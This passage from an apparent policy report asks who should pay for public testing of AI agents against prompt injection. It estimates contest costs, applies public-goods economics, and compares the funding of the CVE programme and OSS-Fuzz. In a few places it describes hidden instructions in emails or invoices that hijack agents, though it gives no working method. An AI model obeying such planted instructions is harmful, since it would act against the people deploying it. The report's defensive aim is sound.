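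The last row is the most worrying for whoever approves the budget. A large programme that tested mostly browser agents could cost several times as much as one that tested mostly email agents, because browser sessions are long. To stay within the same budget, it would have to make fewer attempts or test fewer products.

The large programme could save money without donations by holding four contests a year with $300,000 each, running its saved attacks monthly and using caching. If each contest still drew 1.8 million attempts, the total would fall to about $9 million, two-thirds of it fixed costs. Monthly runs would find new weaknesses more slowly, although the programme could still run the full set whenever a developer updated an agent.

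### Replacing people with automated attackers

Automated attackers might not save much. Contestants cost about 10 cents per attempt in prizes, but an automated attacker uses tokens to read the scenario and write the attack. If it used as many tokens as its target, at the same average price, it would cost 15 cents per attempt. Replacing every contestant in the large programme would then save $2.1 million in prizes but add $3.2 million in model use. With GPT-6.2 Sol as the attacker, the added model use would cost $1.3 million, for a net saving of about $800,000.

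The larger saving would come from software that needs fewer attempts than people do. If it found as much with a tenth of the attempts, at the 15-cent rate, the large programme's total would fall to about $11.5 million. Gray Swan's recent results suggest that this is plausible for familiar kinds of attack. People would still be needed to find new kinds, and they would probably expect more than 10 cents an attempt.

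### Compared with other security programmes

The US government's contract for the CVE programme, which catalogues known software flaws, was worth roughly $29 million in the year to April 2025, nearly twice the large budget. In 2026, technology companies gave $12.5 million in grants for open-source security, enough to run the small programme for more than six years.

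## Why would voluntary payment fall short?

The companies that build and use AI agents could afford even the larger of those two budgets. They might still not fund the testing, because each could read the published results without paying.

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves as much for everyone else and nobody can shut out people who don't pay. Street lighting and national defence are standard examples, and published test results also fit this definition well. The small business can look up how often its email agent obeyed hidden instructions, and a competitor can read the same page and learn just as much. The tests themselves wear out, however, so somebody has to keep paying for new ones, as Esposito and Zhang argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026).

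### Ten deployers and one programme

Suppose a public testing programme costs $3 million a year, and each of ten deployers would save $800,000 a year by avoiding the weakest agents and fixing flaws sooner. Together they would save $8 million a year, $5 million more than the programme costs. But a deployer that paid for the whole programme would lose $2.2 million a year.

| Deployers splitting the bill | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each payer | Net gain to each non-payer |
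|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 million | −$2.2 million | $800,000 |
| 3 | $1 million | −$200,000 | $800,000 |
| 4 | $750,000 | $50,000 | $800,000 |
| 10 | $300,000 | $500,000 | (none) |

Paying is better than having no programme only if at least four deployers join. Even then, those that stay out do better than those that pay. If all ten have agreed and one drops out, the other nine pay $333,000 each and are still better off than with no programme, so they will probably continue. The one that left is $300,000 better off, and each of the ten has the same incentive to leave.

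Alex Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, separates two problems that can make voluntary payment fall short. One is free riding, when a deployer keeps its own money because it expects the others to pay. The other is a lack of assurance, when a deployer that would never knowingly free ride may still refuse to pay because it fears that too few others will join and its money will be wasted.

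Ten deployers is also unrealistically few. If the same $8 million in savings were spread over 1,000 deployers, each would save $8,000 and owe $3,000, and the programme's survival would hardly depend on any one of them. David Hume made this point in 1739, when he wrote that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow but a thousand people cannot. Experiments have since confirmed that people contribute less readily in larger groups, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*. Deployers would also have to know how much testing saves them, and few probably do.

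### Finding flaws and protecting against them

The damage from free riding depends on how people's efforts combine. Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, models several parties who all benefit if a shared system works. Party *i* gains *v*ᵢ if it works and pays *c*ᵢ for each unit of its own effort, *x*ᵢ. Its expected payoff is

P(F) × vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

where F is the combined effort and P(F) is the probability that the system works. Varian compares three ways of combining effort.

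| Case | What F depends on | What happens if each party looks after itself |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The sum of all efforts | The party with the highest benefit relative to its cost does all the work |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort | Nobody does more than the party with the lowest benefit relative to its cost |
| Best shot | The largest effort | As with total effort, one party does all the work |

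In the total-effort case, each party adds effort until another unit would cost it more than it would gain, ignoring the gains to others. Suppose the ten deployers can buy any amount of testing at $400,000 a unit, and *x* units have a probability of 1 − e⁻ˣ of finding a serious flaw before criminals do. Each deployer gains $800,000 if the testers find it first. A deployer acting alone would buy 0.69 units, which gives a 50% chance of success. None of the others would then gain by buying more. If the ten acted together, they would buy three units for $1.2 million and have a 95% chance. Selfish deployers would therefore fund some testing, but far too little, and the amount would stay the same however many other deployers stood to benefit.

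Finding a flaw is close to the best-shot case, because one person can discover a whole family of attacks and a second discovery of the same family adds little. But nobody knows beforehand who will make the discovery, so the search looks more like the total-effort case, in which every extra tester improves the odds.

Protection is different because a published flaw helps the small business only if it installs the update or restricts what its agent can do. This is only partly a weakest-link problem, because a deployer that ignores a warning mostly harms itself and its customers, while a careful competitor stays safe. The weakest-link description fits better when agents deal with each other. For example, an attacker who hijacks a supplier's agent could hide instructions in the genuine invoices the supplier sends to all its customers. Sometimes the developer can fix the model once for everyone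 who uses the new version, which is closer to a best-shot problem. A few payers could fund the search for flaws, but their money would buy little safety if developers and deployers ignored the results.

### Why private testing sells

A developer that pays for a private test gets findings that nobody else has. A tester that publishes everything has much less to sell, because anyone can read the results without paying.

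In Esposito and Zhang's simple model of this, a private producer of tests collects only a fraction, α, of the value that its tests create for everyone. It keeps investing until α times the value of a little more testing equals the cost, but society would benefit from more testing until the full value equals the cost. Suppose an extra round of tests costs $100,000 and is worth $250,000 to everyone who would use the results. If the tester can collect only a fifth of that value, it would earn only $50,000, so it wouldn't run them. Esposito and Zhang assume that α is below one, so their model explains why private producers would invest too little but not by how much.

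Private testing can also be wasteful. If a private test cost $500,000 and gave the same $800,000 in savings, each of the ten deployers would buy one. They would spend $5 million in total, $2 million more than the public programme costs, partly to find the same flaws. Some of the extra money would be well spent, because a private tester can examine a deployer's own tools and permissions. But a small business that couldn't afford a test would learn nothing.

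### When voluntary funding works

Voluntary funding is easiest when one beneficiary gains enough to pay for the whole programme. If one of the ten deployers stood to gain $4 million, it would fund the $3 million programme itself and let the others free ride. Google's support for fuzzing is roughly an example of this. But the arrangement lasts only as long as it suits the payer, and the payer has no reason to fund tests that matter mainly to others.

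Reputation can help too, especially in a small group whose members can see who has paid. The leading AI developers are such a group, which may be one reason they sponsor contests, but the thousands of businesses that deploy agents are not. A sponsor that wants public credit will also probably prefer to pay for prizes, which are only a small part of the cost.

An organiser can also offer a private benefit to those who pay. The economist Mancur Olson gave the example of trade unions that offer members discounted insurance. A testing programme could show payers its results a few weeks early, but non-payers' agents would then stay exposed for longer, which is a poor outcome for a public safety service.

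A more ambitious approach is a pledge that binds only if enough others join. Suppose each of the ten deployers pledges $300,000 on the condition that all ten do. This solves the assurance problem, because nobody pays unless all ten pledge. It also prevents free riding, because one refusal cancels the programme and costs the refuser its $500,000 net gain. But a deployer that expects another to refuse has no reason to pledge, so the plan can still fail. If the organiser needs only eight pledges, two deployers can free ride.

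Tabarrok's solution is to pay the people who pledged if the plan fails. Suppose the organiser promises $20,000 to each deployer that pledged. A deployer that expects the plan to fail should pledge to collect the $20,000, and one that expects all the others to pledge should pledge to get the programme. The organiser would owe at most $180,000, if nine deployers pledged and one refused.

This depends on the organiser knowing that each deployer values the programme at more than $300,000. If one values it at only $200,000, it will refuse when the others pledge, and the plan will fail. The blog post *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that, for this reason, such contracts can't raise much money in most realistic conditions. In one version of Tabarrok's model, where people's valuations are private and spread evenly from zero to a maximum, a profit-seeking organiser succeeds only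 half the time.

Laboratory results are more encouraging. In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) gave groups of ten people two minutes to fund projects that cost 300 experimental dollars and were worth about 600 to the group. Without bonuses, campaigns that started slowly failed, usually by a wide margin. A 20% bonus on pledges made in the first minute, payable only if the campaign failed, raised the success rate by more than half. But every project was worth funding, and participants knew exactly what it was worth to them, whereas deployers would not know exactly what public testing was worth to them.

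Academic journals have tried conditional payment through a model called Subscribe to Open. If enough libraries renew their subscriptions, the publisher makes that year's articles free to everyone. Otherwise, the articles go behind a paywall. When Annual Reviews, a nonprofit publisher, was preparing its scheme, it offered libraries a 5% discount and declined to announce a funding threshold. Its executives explained that some libraries might hold back if they thought others would meet the threshold (Michael, 2019, *Subscribe To Open*).

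The model has worked fairly well. De Gruyter Brill (2026) opened all 124 journals in its scheme, with every participating title meeting its threshold for the sixth year in a row, and the Royal Society (2026) opened eight. The European Mathematical Society's publisher raised enough to open all 22 of its journals but missed a second target that would have paid for improvements (Simonite, 2026, *EMS Press announces third year of full open access*). Results were more mixed at Karger, where one of four journals went back to subscriptions after three open years and another reopened after two closed ones.

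Voluntary schemes to make journals free to read started with libraries that already paid for the journals and would lose access if the scheme failed. A testing programme has no such subscribers. It could threaten to show results only to those who pay, but if it did, the results would no longer be public. A journal can also keep publishing behind a paywall for two years, but a testing programme that lost its funding for that long would probably lose its staff and its best testers.

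### Three ways to share the bill

If voluntary payments don't cover the cost of testing, somebody has to decide who pays the rest. Philosophers have debated a similar question about the costs of climate change, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* describes three principles that could also apply here.

Under the first principle, those who benefit pay. In the climate debate, these are the people who gained from the activities that caused emissions. For testing, they could include everyone who gains from the results, such as deployers, their customers, insurers, and developers that receive free reports of flaws. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to charging people for benefits they never asked for, which he compared to throwing books into their houses and demanding payment. His critics reply with the example of a village that needs a fence against tigers. The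 fence is worth far more to each villager than it costs them, and it cannot protect one household without protecting all of them, so it seems fair to ask everyone to contribute.

Nobody can keep the results of public testing from non-payers. But the testing may not be worth the cost to a company whose agent only summarises internal memos. If that company had to pay anyway, it would be what Tabarrok calls a "forced rider" in Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), meaning someone who must pay more for a public good than it is worth to them. Charging companies according to how much outside material their agents handle would reduce this problem.

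Under the second principle, those who create the risk pay. Developers would owe the most because they sell models that can't reliably distinguish instructions from data, and deployers that give agents access to money would owe something too. Developers would still owe this even if they argued that the criminal who writes the fake invoice creates the risk, because no one can bill criminals and developers have known since at least the spring 2025 contest that attackers can break their models.

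Varian's model gives another reason to charge developers. In the total-effort case, the best incentive is a fine, equal to everyone else's losses, on the party that can prevent failure most cheaply. For many flaws, that party is probably the developer. But a flat annual fee would not create this incentive, because a developer would pay the same whether or not its agents were safe.

Under the third principle, those most able to pay contribute the most, which would mean the largest technology companies or, through income tax, better-off taxpayers. But this ignores who caused the problem and who benefits. A rich mining company that uses no agents would pay more than a start-up whose agents leak customers' data. Supporters could reply that ability to pay works better as a limit on the other two principles. Many philosophers would excuse very poor people from climate costs even if they had caused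 emissions, and a testing programme could likewise exempt small firms. The moral case for exempting a start-up is weaker, because a company has no right to a decent standard of living, but collecting small sums from thousands of firms may not be worth the trouble.

Large developers would pay under all three principles. The small business with the email agent is a harder case. It benefits from testing and adds some risk by connecting the agent to its bank account, but it has little money to spare.

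## How is the CVE programme paid for?

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme is a shared public catalogue that gives each publicly known software flaw its own identifier, such as CVE-2024-43573 for a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Almost everyone in software security uses the catalogue, but very few pay for it directly. The US government has funded the programme's central operations since 1999. This avoids the free-rider problem but makes security teams around the world dependent on one government, which came within a day of letting the contract lapse in April 2025.

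### From a report to a catalogue entry

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a popular accounting program that lets an attacker take over a computer when someone opens a certain kind of invoice file. The researcher reports it to the company that makes the program. If that company is a CVE Numbering Authority, its own security staff confirm the flaw and give it a number. There were more than 460 of these authorities in 2025 (SecurityWeek, 2025). Many are software companies, and others are government bodies or platforms that handle researchers' reports.

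If the company is not a numbering authority, the researcher can turn to MITRE, the US nonprofit that operates the programme and acts as the numbering authority of last resort. Both finders and software suppliers can ask MITRE for a number through the CVE Program's web form.

The company then writes a fix and publishes a record that describes the flaw and lists the affected versions. MITRE runs the systems that collect these records into one public list. Other organisations add details such as the flaw's severity and whether criminals are already using it. Security tools read all of this automatically and alert the small business's IT supplier to install the update.

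| Step | Who does the work | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | A researcher | The researcher, an employer or a bug bounty |
| Confirming and numbering it | A numbering authority | The authority itself |
| Numbering it as a last resort | MITRE | US taxpayers |
| Running the catalogue | MITRE | US taxpayers |
| Adding analysis | US agencies and security companies | US taxpayers and the companies' customers |
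| Writing the fix | The software's maker | The maker |

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, pays MITRE the taxpayers' share. The numbering authorities are not paid for their work. They probably do it because their customers expect it, and because it gives them some control over when records about their own products appear and how those records describe the flaws.

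### What the government pays

Press reports of the contract's price differ widely. SecurityWeek put it at $29 million, KrebsOnSecurity (2025) at about $40 million, and Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension* (2025) at $57.8 million.

HigherGov's contract record, *70RSAT20D00000001-70RCSJ24FR0000018*, lists the $57.8 million as a ceiling for the 23 months from April 17, 2024 to March 16, 2026, or about $30 million a year. The last 11 months are an option. The $29 million figure is half the ceiling, so it is probably a limit for the first year. By mid-April 2025, CISA had committed $24.2 million.

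Even $24.2 million is too high a price for the catalogue alone, because the order also covers Common Weakness Enumeration, a companion list of the types of mistake that cause flaws, and general engineering advice for the agency. But that figure leaves out some CVE funding. HigherGov's *DOCSB134114CQ0010-1333ND25FNB770134* lists a separate order to MITRE, worth $8.2 million, for "CVE support services" in the year from September 2025.

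Outsiders have found it hard to get a precise figure. Martin (2024) filed a public records request, *CISA*, asking what the government had paid MITRE for CVE in 2023, and the request's page gives no estimated completion date. Earlier orders, which appear to be for the same work, were smaller. According to HigherGov, CISA committed $16.3 million in the year from April 2020 and, under the order that followed, $18.2 million in the year from April 2023.

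### The near-lapse of April 2025

On April 15, 2025, Yosry Barsoum, a vice president of MITRE, warned the CVE Board in a letter that the contract would expire the next day. The board is a group of security specialists, mostly from companies, who guide the programme. The letter leaked almost immediately, as one board member recalls in runZero's *CVE Marches On* (2025).

MITRE told KrebsOnSecurity that the existing list would stay online but no new flaws would be added after April 16. Software companies could still have confirmed flaws in their own products, but their customers would have had to check hundreds of places for the announcements. Matt Tait, of the security company Corellium, told KrebsOnSecurity that businesses would then be more likely to update the wrong things first and leave hackable software running longer.

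The warning was plausible because the government was cutting both organisations. CISA faced deep cuts to its staff and budget. MITRE was laying off 442 people after the government cancelled more than $28 million of its contracts, according to a local report that Infosecurity Magazine cites. CISA first said that the contract "will lapse", in a statement that ThreatDown quotes. That night it used its option to extend the contract by 11 months, and it announced the extension the next morning, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse*.

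CISA and MITRE explained the scare differently. Matt Hartman, then CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, later wrote that there had been "no funding issue", only a problem with contract administration that the agency had solved in time (Hartman). Barsoum said that CISA had "identified incremental funding", which suggests that somebody had to find the money. Both accounts could be partly right, because the option gave CISA the right to extend the contract but did not itself set aside the money to do so. People close to the programme also told KrebsOnSecurity that its budget had been left undecided until the last minute before.

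On April 16 a group of board members announced the CVE Foundation, a nonprofit that would take over the programme. They had been planning it for a year. They argued that a catalogue the whole world relies on should not depend on a single government, for the sake of its survival and neutrality. They did not say who would fund the foundation. CISA had extended the contract the night before, so the announcement probably didn't prompt the extension.

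### A protected budget line with secret terms

The extension was due to run out in March 2026. In January the board heard that there would be "no funding cliff in March", and in March CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract. Pete Allor, a board member and co-founder of the CVE Foundation, told CSO Online that CVE used to compete with other projects for whatever was left in CISA's budget. As Allor understands it, CISA now funds CVE before it allocates that remaining money.

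This is a real improvement if the description is accurate, but the description comes from people around the programme who spoke to a reporter. CISA has said publicly that the programme is "fully funded", without giving an amount or an end date. A budget line is also easier to undo than a law. The agency has lost staff and money. In March 2026 it had gone more than a year without a Senate-confirmed director, so the next leadership may have other priorities.

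The board cannot check either. One member asked for the contract at several meetings, and MITRE refused, citing legal protections. A public records request for it had also gone unanswered. An unnamed source close to the programme described it to CSO Online as "a mystery contract with a mystery number". In May 2025, board members were already compiling questions about the programme's funding to send to CISA, according to minutes from the CVE Program (2025).

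Homeland Security has also renewed the umbrella contract through which it orders work from MITRE. HigherGov's *70RSAT26D00000001* lists the contract's ceiling as $400 million, but that limit covers many projects, so it doesn't show how much goes to CVE.

The secrecy matters because the board mostly advises and MITRE makes the final decisions. Without seeing the contract, board members can't tell what MITRE has promised to deliver, how CISA measures success, or when the next negotiation is due. Allor argued that an organisation that claims to work for the public good has to say how it measures that good.

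### The defence bill and the quality plan

In June 2026 two members of Congress, Delia Ramirez and George Whitesides, proposed using the annual defence bill to write the programme into law. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* that the measure would give CISA a formal legal role and create a 15-member board. Sponsors of smaller measures often try to attach them to the defence bill because Congress has passed one every year since 1961.

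Tod Beardsley, a board member who used to work at CISA, reviewed the amendment for the security company runZero (2026). Under the amendment, money for CVE would stay available until CISA spent it, whereas most federal money expires at the end of a fiscal year. CISA could accept voluntary contributions from abroad. Its director would appoint the board's rotating members but could remove members only for specific causes, such as neglect of duty. CISA and NIST would also have to write a ten-year plan for modernising the catalogue.

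Beardsley liked much of the amendment, including a board with real authority over MITRE. CISA has three of the board's 24 seats and no power to appoint anyone, but it already has a lot of influence because it pays for everything. The amendment would make that influence official. Beardsley worried that other countries might respond by building their own systems, but noted that they cooperate happily with NASA and other openly American programmes.

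The proposal then stalled. On June 30 the House voted down the rule for debating the bill, and in July the committee that chooses which amendments get a vote did not select this one (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). The Senate's version did not mention CVE. In August Lindsey Cerkovnik, one of CISA's representatives on the board, said a law would bring benefits and challenges, and officials warned against rigid rules that could stop the programme from adapting.

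The agency has an interest in keeping its freedom, but the warning is reasonable. AI tools now find software flaws so quickly that a procedure fixed by law in 2026 could be out of date within a year or two. More than 67,000 new records had appeared by mid-September, and *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) gives a forecast of 96,000 for the whole year. A law could guarantee the money and require publication of the contract while leaving the technical rules to the board.

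In September CISA published a plan for improving the catalogue's quality, covering governance, participation, data systems and the content of records. Experts interviewed for *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) mostly liked the plan's aims but doubted its details. Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on product identifiers, said it ignored the most important problem, which is that a large and growing share of new records have no machine-readable name for the affected software. Security tools need that name to match a record to a product and warn users automatically. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on flaws, said CISA could already measure many of the proposed signs of success but doesn't publish the figures.

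At the end of 2026 the programme has money, apparently for some time, but outsiders can't read the contract that provides it, and no law protects the programme.

### The backlog at the National Vulnerability Database

NIST runs a second catalogue, the National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity scores and standard product names to CVE records. US taxpayers also fund this database, through the Department of Commerce. In February 2024 NIST sharply slowed this work, and a backlog of thousands of records built up. When the CVE contract nearly lapsed a year later, The Stack wrote that the database was arguably in even worse trouble than CVE.

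NIST's staff could not keep up with the growing number of CVE records. Submissions to its database rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to Starks. If NIST's budget had stayed flat, it would have had about 28% as much money for each record in 2025 as in 2020.

The CVE programme coped with the same surge in records on what looks like a modest increase in funding. CISA's yearly commitments to MITRE appear to have grown by about half between the 2020 order and April 2025. This was probably enough because hundreds of numbering authorities did most of the extra work, whereas NIST tried to analyse each record centrally. Software companies that publish more flaws also have to do more of the cataloguing, so the labour available for it grows roughly in step with the number of flaws.

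But unpaid work is uneven. The missing product names that Alrich complained about are an example, since a company gains little from filling in fields that mainly help other people's security tools. CISA now publishes some of the missing analysis, and many security companies and large businesses do their own risk assessments. Some of these efforts duplicate each other, and a small business without a security team has to rely on whatever is free.

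### The European catalogues

In spring 2025, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, launched a European vulnerability database that gathers public information from many sources. EU law had required the database before the CVE scare, so the timing was partly a coincidence, but the scare gave people a reason to want it. Luxembourg's national computer incident centre introduced a more radical alternative called GCVE, in which participating organisations assign numbers without a central authority.

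Neither has replaced CVE. ENISA remains part of the CVE programme, and a spokesperson told CSO Online that the agency has no view of how the programme is funded. Officials have reportedly begun to discuss changing the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a product security law, to refer to an identifier that ENISA manages. That would matter more than launching a database, because companies selling software in Europe might then have to use that identifier.

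Concern about relying on one payer goes beyond Europe. *The CVE Funding Crisis* (2025), a commentary from RSIS in Singapore, warns that global dependence on a single registry is dangerous. *Strengthening the CVE Program*, from a group of technology companies called the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, calls for more international cooperation because CVE relies so heavily on US oversight and money.

### One public payer, a foundation or several catalogues

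CISA wants to stay in charge of the CVE programme. Andersen, in *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program*, presents the agency as the programme's natural leader, and CISA's 2025 vision calls for "conflict-free and vendor-neutral stewardship", with data that stay free for everyone. Neutrality is a good argument against a foundation that depends on software companies, because the firms whose flaws it lists would be funding it. The US government has also kept the catalogue running for more than 25 years, with no break in service even in April 2025.

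However, a government funder isn't neutral in every respect. Some Europeans don't want to send technical data directly to a US-funded body, according to an unnamed source cited by CSO Online. Relying on a single government also means that no other funder can step in quickly if that government stops paying.

A foundation would spread that risk across many payers, but it would have to persuade them to pay for something they now get free. If the 460 numbering authorities split $29 million equally, each would owe about $63,000 a year, which Microsoft could easily pay but a volunteer software project could not. If the largest companies paid most of the bill, the foundation would depend on them instead of on CISA.

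A commenter on KrebsOnSecurity's report suggested charging companies for each flaw in the catalogue, so those with worse software would pay more. This fits the principle that those who create the risk should pay, but it would also reward companies for not disclosing flaws. The CVE Foundation hasn't had to solve these problems, since the new contract ended the emergency. Allor told CSO Online that the foundation was reconsidering its plans.

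With several linked catalogues, the loss of one payer would do less damage. But it is confusing when the same flaw has several numbers, or when one catalogue lists a flaw that another leaves out. Beardsley fears a return to the separate numbering systems that the field spent 25 years bringing together. A catalogue that mostly copies CVE's records is also a weak backup, because if CVE stopped, it would preserve the old entries but could not replace the new ones CVE would have added.

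On this evidence, one shared numbering system with several funders looks better than any of the three pure options. The defence amendment would have moved towards this by letting CISA accept foreign money. But it would also have given the US more control over the board, and governments that dislike depending on the US may not want to pay for a programme it runs.

### What would carry over to agent testing

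The most useful part of the CVE model is its division of labour. A small paid core maintains the shared rules, systems and public list, while hundreds of organisations do the work that grows with the number of flaws. A testing programme for AI agents could likewise keep the scenarios and results in one place and ask developers to confirm attacks on their own products and fix the flaws.

The savings would be smaller, though, because recording a known flaw is much cheaper than finding one. At $30 million a year, 96,000 records would cost a little over $300 each, and none of that money goes towards finding flaws. In the larger of the two testing budgets, more than half the money goes towards attacking the agents and about 6% towards human review of reports, the part most like a numbering authority's work. Handing all of that review to developers would therefore save little, and each developer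 would rule on attacks against its own product.

CVE has faced that conflict of interest for years and has partly managed it through common rules, with MITRE as a last resort. The conflict would be harder to manage with agents, because the same attack can work on one attempt and fail on the next. A given version of the accounting program either has the flaw or doesn't, and anyone with the right file can check. A hidden instruction that works in 3% of attempts will more likely than not fail 20 times in a row, so a developer could honestly report that the attack doesn't work.

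Running more attempts solves that problem cheaply. With 99 attempts, the chance of seeing at least one failure rises to 95%, and at 15 cents an attempt the test costs about $15. It is harder to agree on what belongs in the catalogue. Somebody has to decide whether a 3% attack success rate counts as a flaw, whether 0.3% after an update counts as fixed, and whether two differently worded emails are the same attack. AI-assisted research has made duplicates a current concern even for ordinary software. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for August describe a pilot in which frontier AI researchers act as numbering authorities, and a follow-up group to review duplicate findings and credit.

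An entry about an agent would also go out of date without regular retesting. Old CVE records cost almost nothing to keep because their lists of affected versions stay true after publication. In the large programme, the weekly runs of saved attacks alone would cost about $3.9 million a year, and that cost would grow with every attack added.

Many weaknesses in agents would not fit a shared catalogue. CVE's numbering rules leave out many flaws that exist only in one organisation's configuration of a web service. If the small business lets its email agent pay any account without approval, no public list would include that flaw, because it is in the business's own setup. A catalogue could still warn about the general pattern, as CVE's companion list of weaknesses does for programming mistakes.

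CISA rescued CVE within a day, probably because security teams everywhere depend on it and protested at once. A new publicly funded testing programme would have few such users. If its contract lapsed, no business's software would stop working, and its old scores would stay online and look as valid as before. The programme would therefore need several years of committed funding from the start, a published contract, and a deadline, well before the contract ends, for the payer to say whether it will renew.

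## Who pays for continuous fuzzing?

The US government pays for a catalogue of software flaws that other people have found, while Google pays to find flaws through a free service called OSS-Fuzz. Since December 2016, OSS-Fuzz has continuously tested widely used open-source software (software whose code anyone may read and change). It is the closest thing ordinary software has to a standing testing programme, and it depends on one company's money and many volunteers' time.

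### From a test harness to a published flaw

Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to find those that make it fail. Suppose an accounting program reads invoice files with a free library that two volunteers maintain. Following Google's *Architecture*, a guide to the service, testing the library would go like this:

1. One of the volunteers writes a fuzz target, also called a harness. This is a short piece of code that passes the fuzzer's data to the part of the library that reads invoices.
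2. Google decides whether to accept the library. Under Google's *Accepting New Projects*, it must have many users or be critical to the world's IT infrastructure.
3. Google's machines build the library and start fuzzing it. The fuzzer favours inputs that reach new parts of the code.
4. When an input crashes the library, the system checks whether it has seen that crash before. It then cuts the input down to a small file that still causes the crash, and works out roughly when the flaw entered the code.
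5. The system sends the volunteers a private report.
6. The volunteers write a fix, and the system confirms that the file no longer crashes the library.
7. Google makes the report public once it has verified the fix, or after 90 days if that comes first.

Google's *Bug disclosure guidelines* allow up to 14 extra days if the maintainers have already scheduled a fix. Otherwise the deadline applies whether or not they have done anything.

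Testing never stops, so the service can catch a new mistake before many people install the affected software. Chang, Arya and colleagues reported in *OSS-Fuzz* (2017) that the service often found flaws within hours of the change that caused them.

### What Google pays for and what volunteers do

Google provides the machines and engineers that run OSS-Fuzz, and it rewards people who connect projects to it. In 2017 it offered $1,000 for a basic connection and up to $20,000 for a thorough one. By the time it raised the maximum to $30,000, it had paid over $600,000 to more than 65 contributors, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Shells Out $600,000 for OSS-Fuzz Project Integrations*. That is about $9,000 each. Google now also offers up to $1,000 for each 10% increase in a project's coverage (the share of its code that the tests reach), according to its *OSS-Fuzz Reward Program Rules*. It doesn't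 appear to publish what the machines and staff cost.

Volunteers still have to write most of the fuzz targets, keep them working and fix the flaws. The rewards only partly make up for this work, and some projects neglect it. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* reports that in December 2024 a researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a program for playing media files, after seven years of continuous fuzzing. GStreamer had two active fuzz targets, which reached about 19% of its code, while OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic, had 139.

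Some developers treat joining OSS-Fuzz as a formality and assume that Google is now protecting them. A few projects don't build correctly, so the service isn't testing them. A public programme for AI agents could mislead people in the same way if it listed an agent as "tested" without saying how much of the agent's behaviour the tests covered.

Even so, OSS-Fuzz has found many flaws. The table combines figures from Chang and colleagues, Ruhstaller and Chang's *A New Chapter for OSS-Fuzz* (2018), CNCF's *Fuzzing handbook*, and Ecosyste.ms's copy of Google's project page.

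| Date | Bugs found since launch | Average per month since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | 1,000 | 200 |
| November 2018 | 9,000 | 440 |
| August 2023 | 36,000 | 470 |
| May 2025 | 50,000 | 670 |

According to the May 2025 page, the service has also helped fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities, which are bugs that attackers could use. The monthly averages are approximate, partly because the later totals may count only fixed bugs. But the service was clearly still finding flaws after eight years. It had grown from 47 projects to about 1,000, and programmers keep introducing bugs as they write new code.

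### AI-written harnesses and patches

Google has been using AI to do more of the volunteers' work. It began generating fuzz targets with a language model in 2023. By November 2024 these targets had reached 370,000 more lines of code across 272 projects, according to SC Media, and had exposed 26 vulnerabilities. One had been in OpenSSL for about two decades. The model drafted each target and fixed compilation errors, but people still had to investigate the crashes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities*.

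In July 2026 Google started sending fixes too. When OSS-Fuzz finds a memory error in a project written in C or C++, an AI agent called CodeMender looks for the cause and writes a patch. The system tests the patch, and for now a Google engineer reviews it. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) says that Google withholds these patches from projects that restrict AI-written code.

AI can also look for flaws without fuzzing. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two systems that Google regularly uses to look for flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Between April and September 2026, BigSleep, an AI bug-finder, found 45 vulnerabilities that led to fixes, and Fuzzilli, a fuzzer, found 37. Only about a quarter of the bugs overlapped, although separate experiments put the potential overlap at roughly 60%. Groß recommends using both.

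Groß could not yet say which system costs less per bug. But Kilian and Ingram say most open-source projects cannot afford on their own to scan large projects continuously with the best AI models. AI therefore saves volunteers' time but probably makes them more dependent on whoever pays for the models.

### Why Google pays, and what would happen if it stopped

Ruhstaller and Chang write that Google supports OSS-Fuzz because it relies on open-source software in its own products and internal systems. A flaw in a free library could also affect a Google service that uses it. Google needs this kind of testing for its own software too. ClusterFuzz, the system behind OSS-Fuzz, also handles bug reports for Chrome, so extending it to outside projects probably costs Google less than starting from scratch would cost another company. Google presumably gains some goodwill as well.

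Google seems to gain enough from continuous fuzzing to pay for it even though its competitors use the same libraries for free, as Varian's model would predict.

Google has no obvious obligation to keep funding OSS-Fuzz. Its rules let it cancel the rewards at any time, though these are a small part of the service. If it closed the service, much of the tooling would remain, because ClusterFuzz is open source and many fuzz targets are in the projects' own code. Large companies could run the tests themselves, but the two volunteers with the invoice library would have to find machines and someone to maintain them. Many such projects would probably stop fuzzing.

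The engineers who know how the system works might be harder to replace than the computing, especially at short notice. According to GitHub, the system covers more than 1,300 projects. If each one kept four processor cores busy all year, at 4 cents an hour per core, the computing would cost about $1.8 million. The core count and hourly price are guesses, but several technology companies could afford many times that amount.

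### Two companies that withdrew their services

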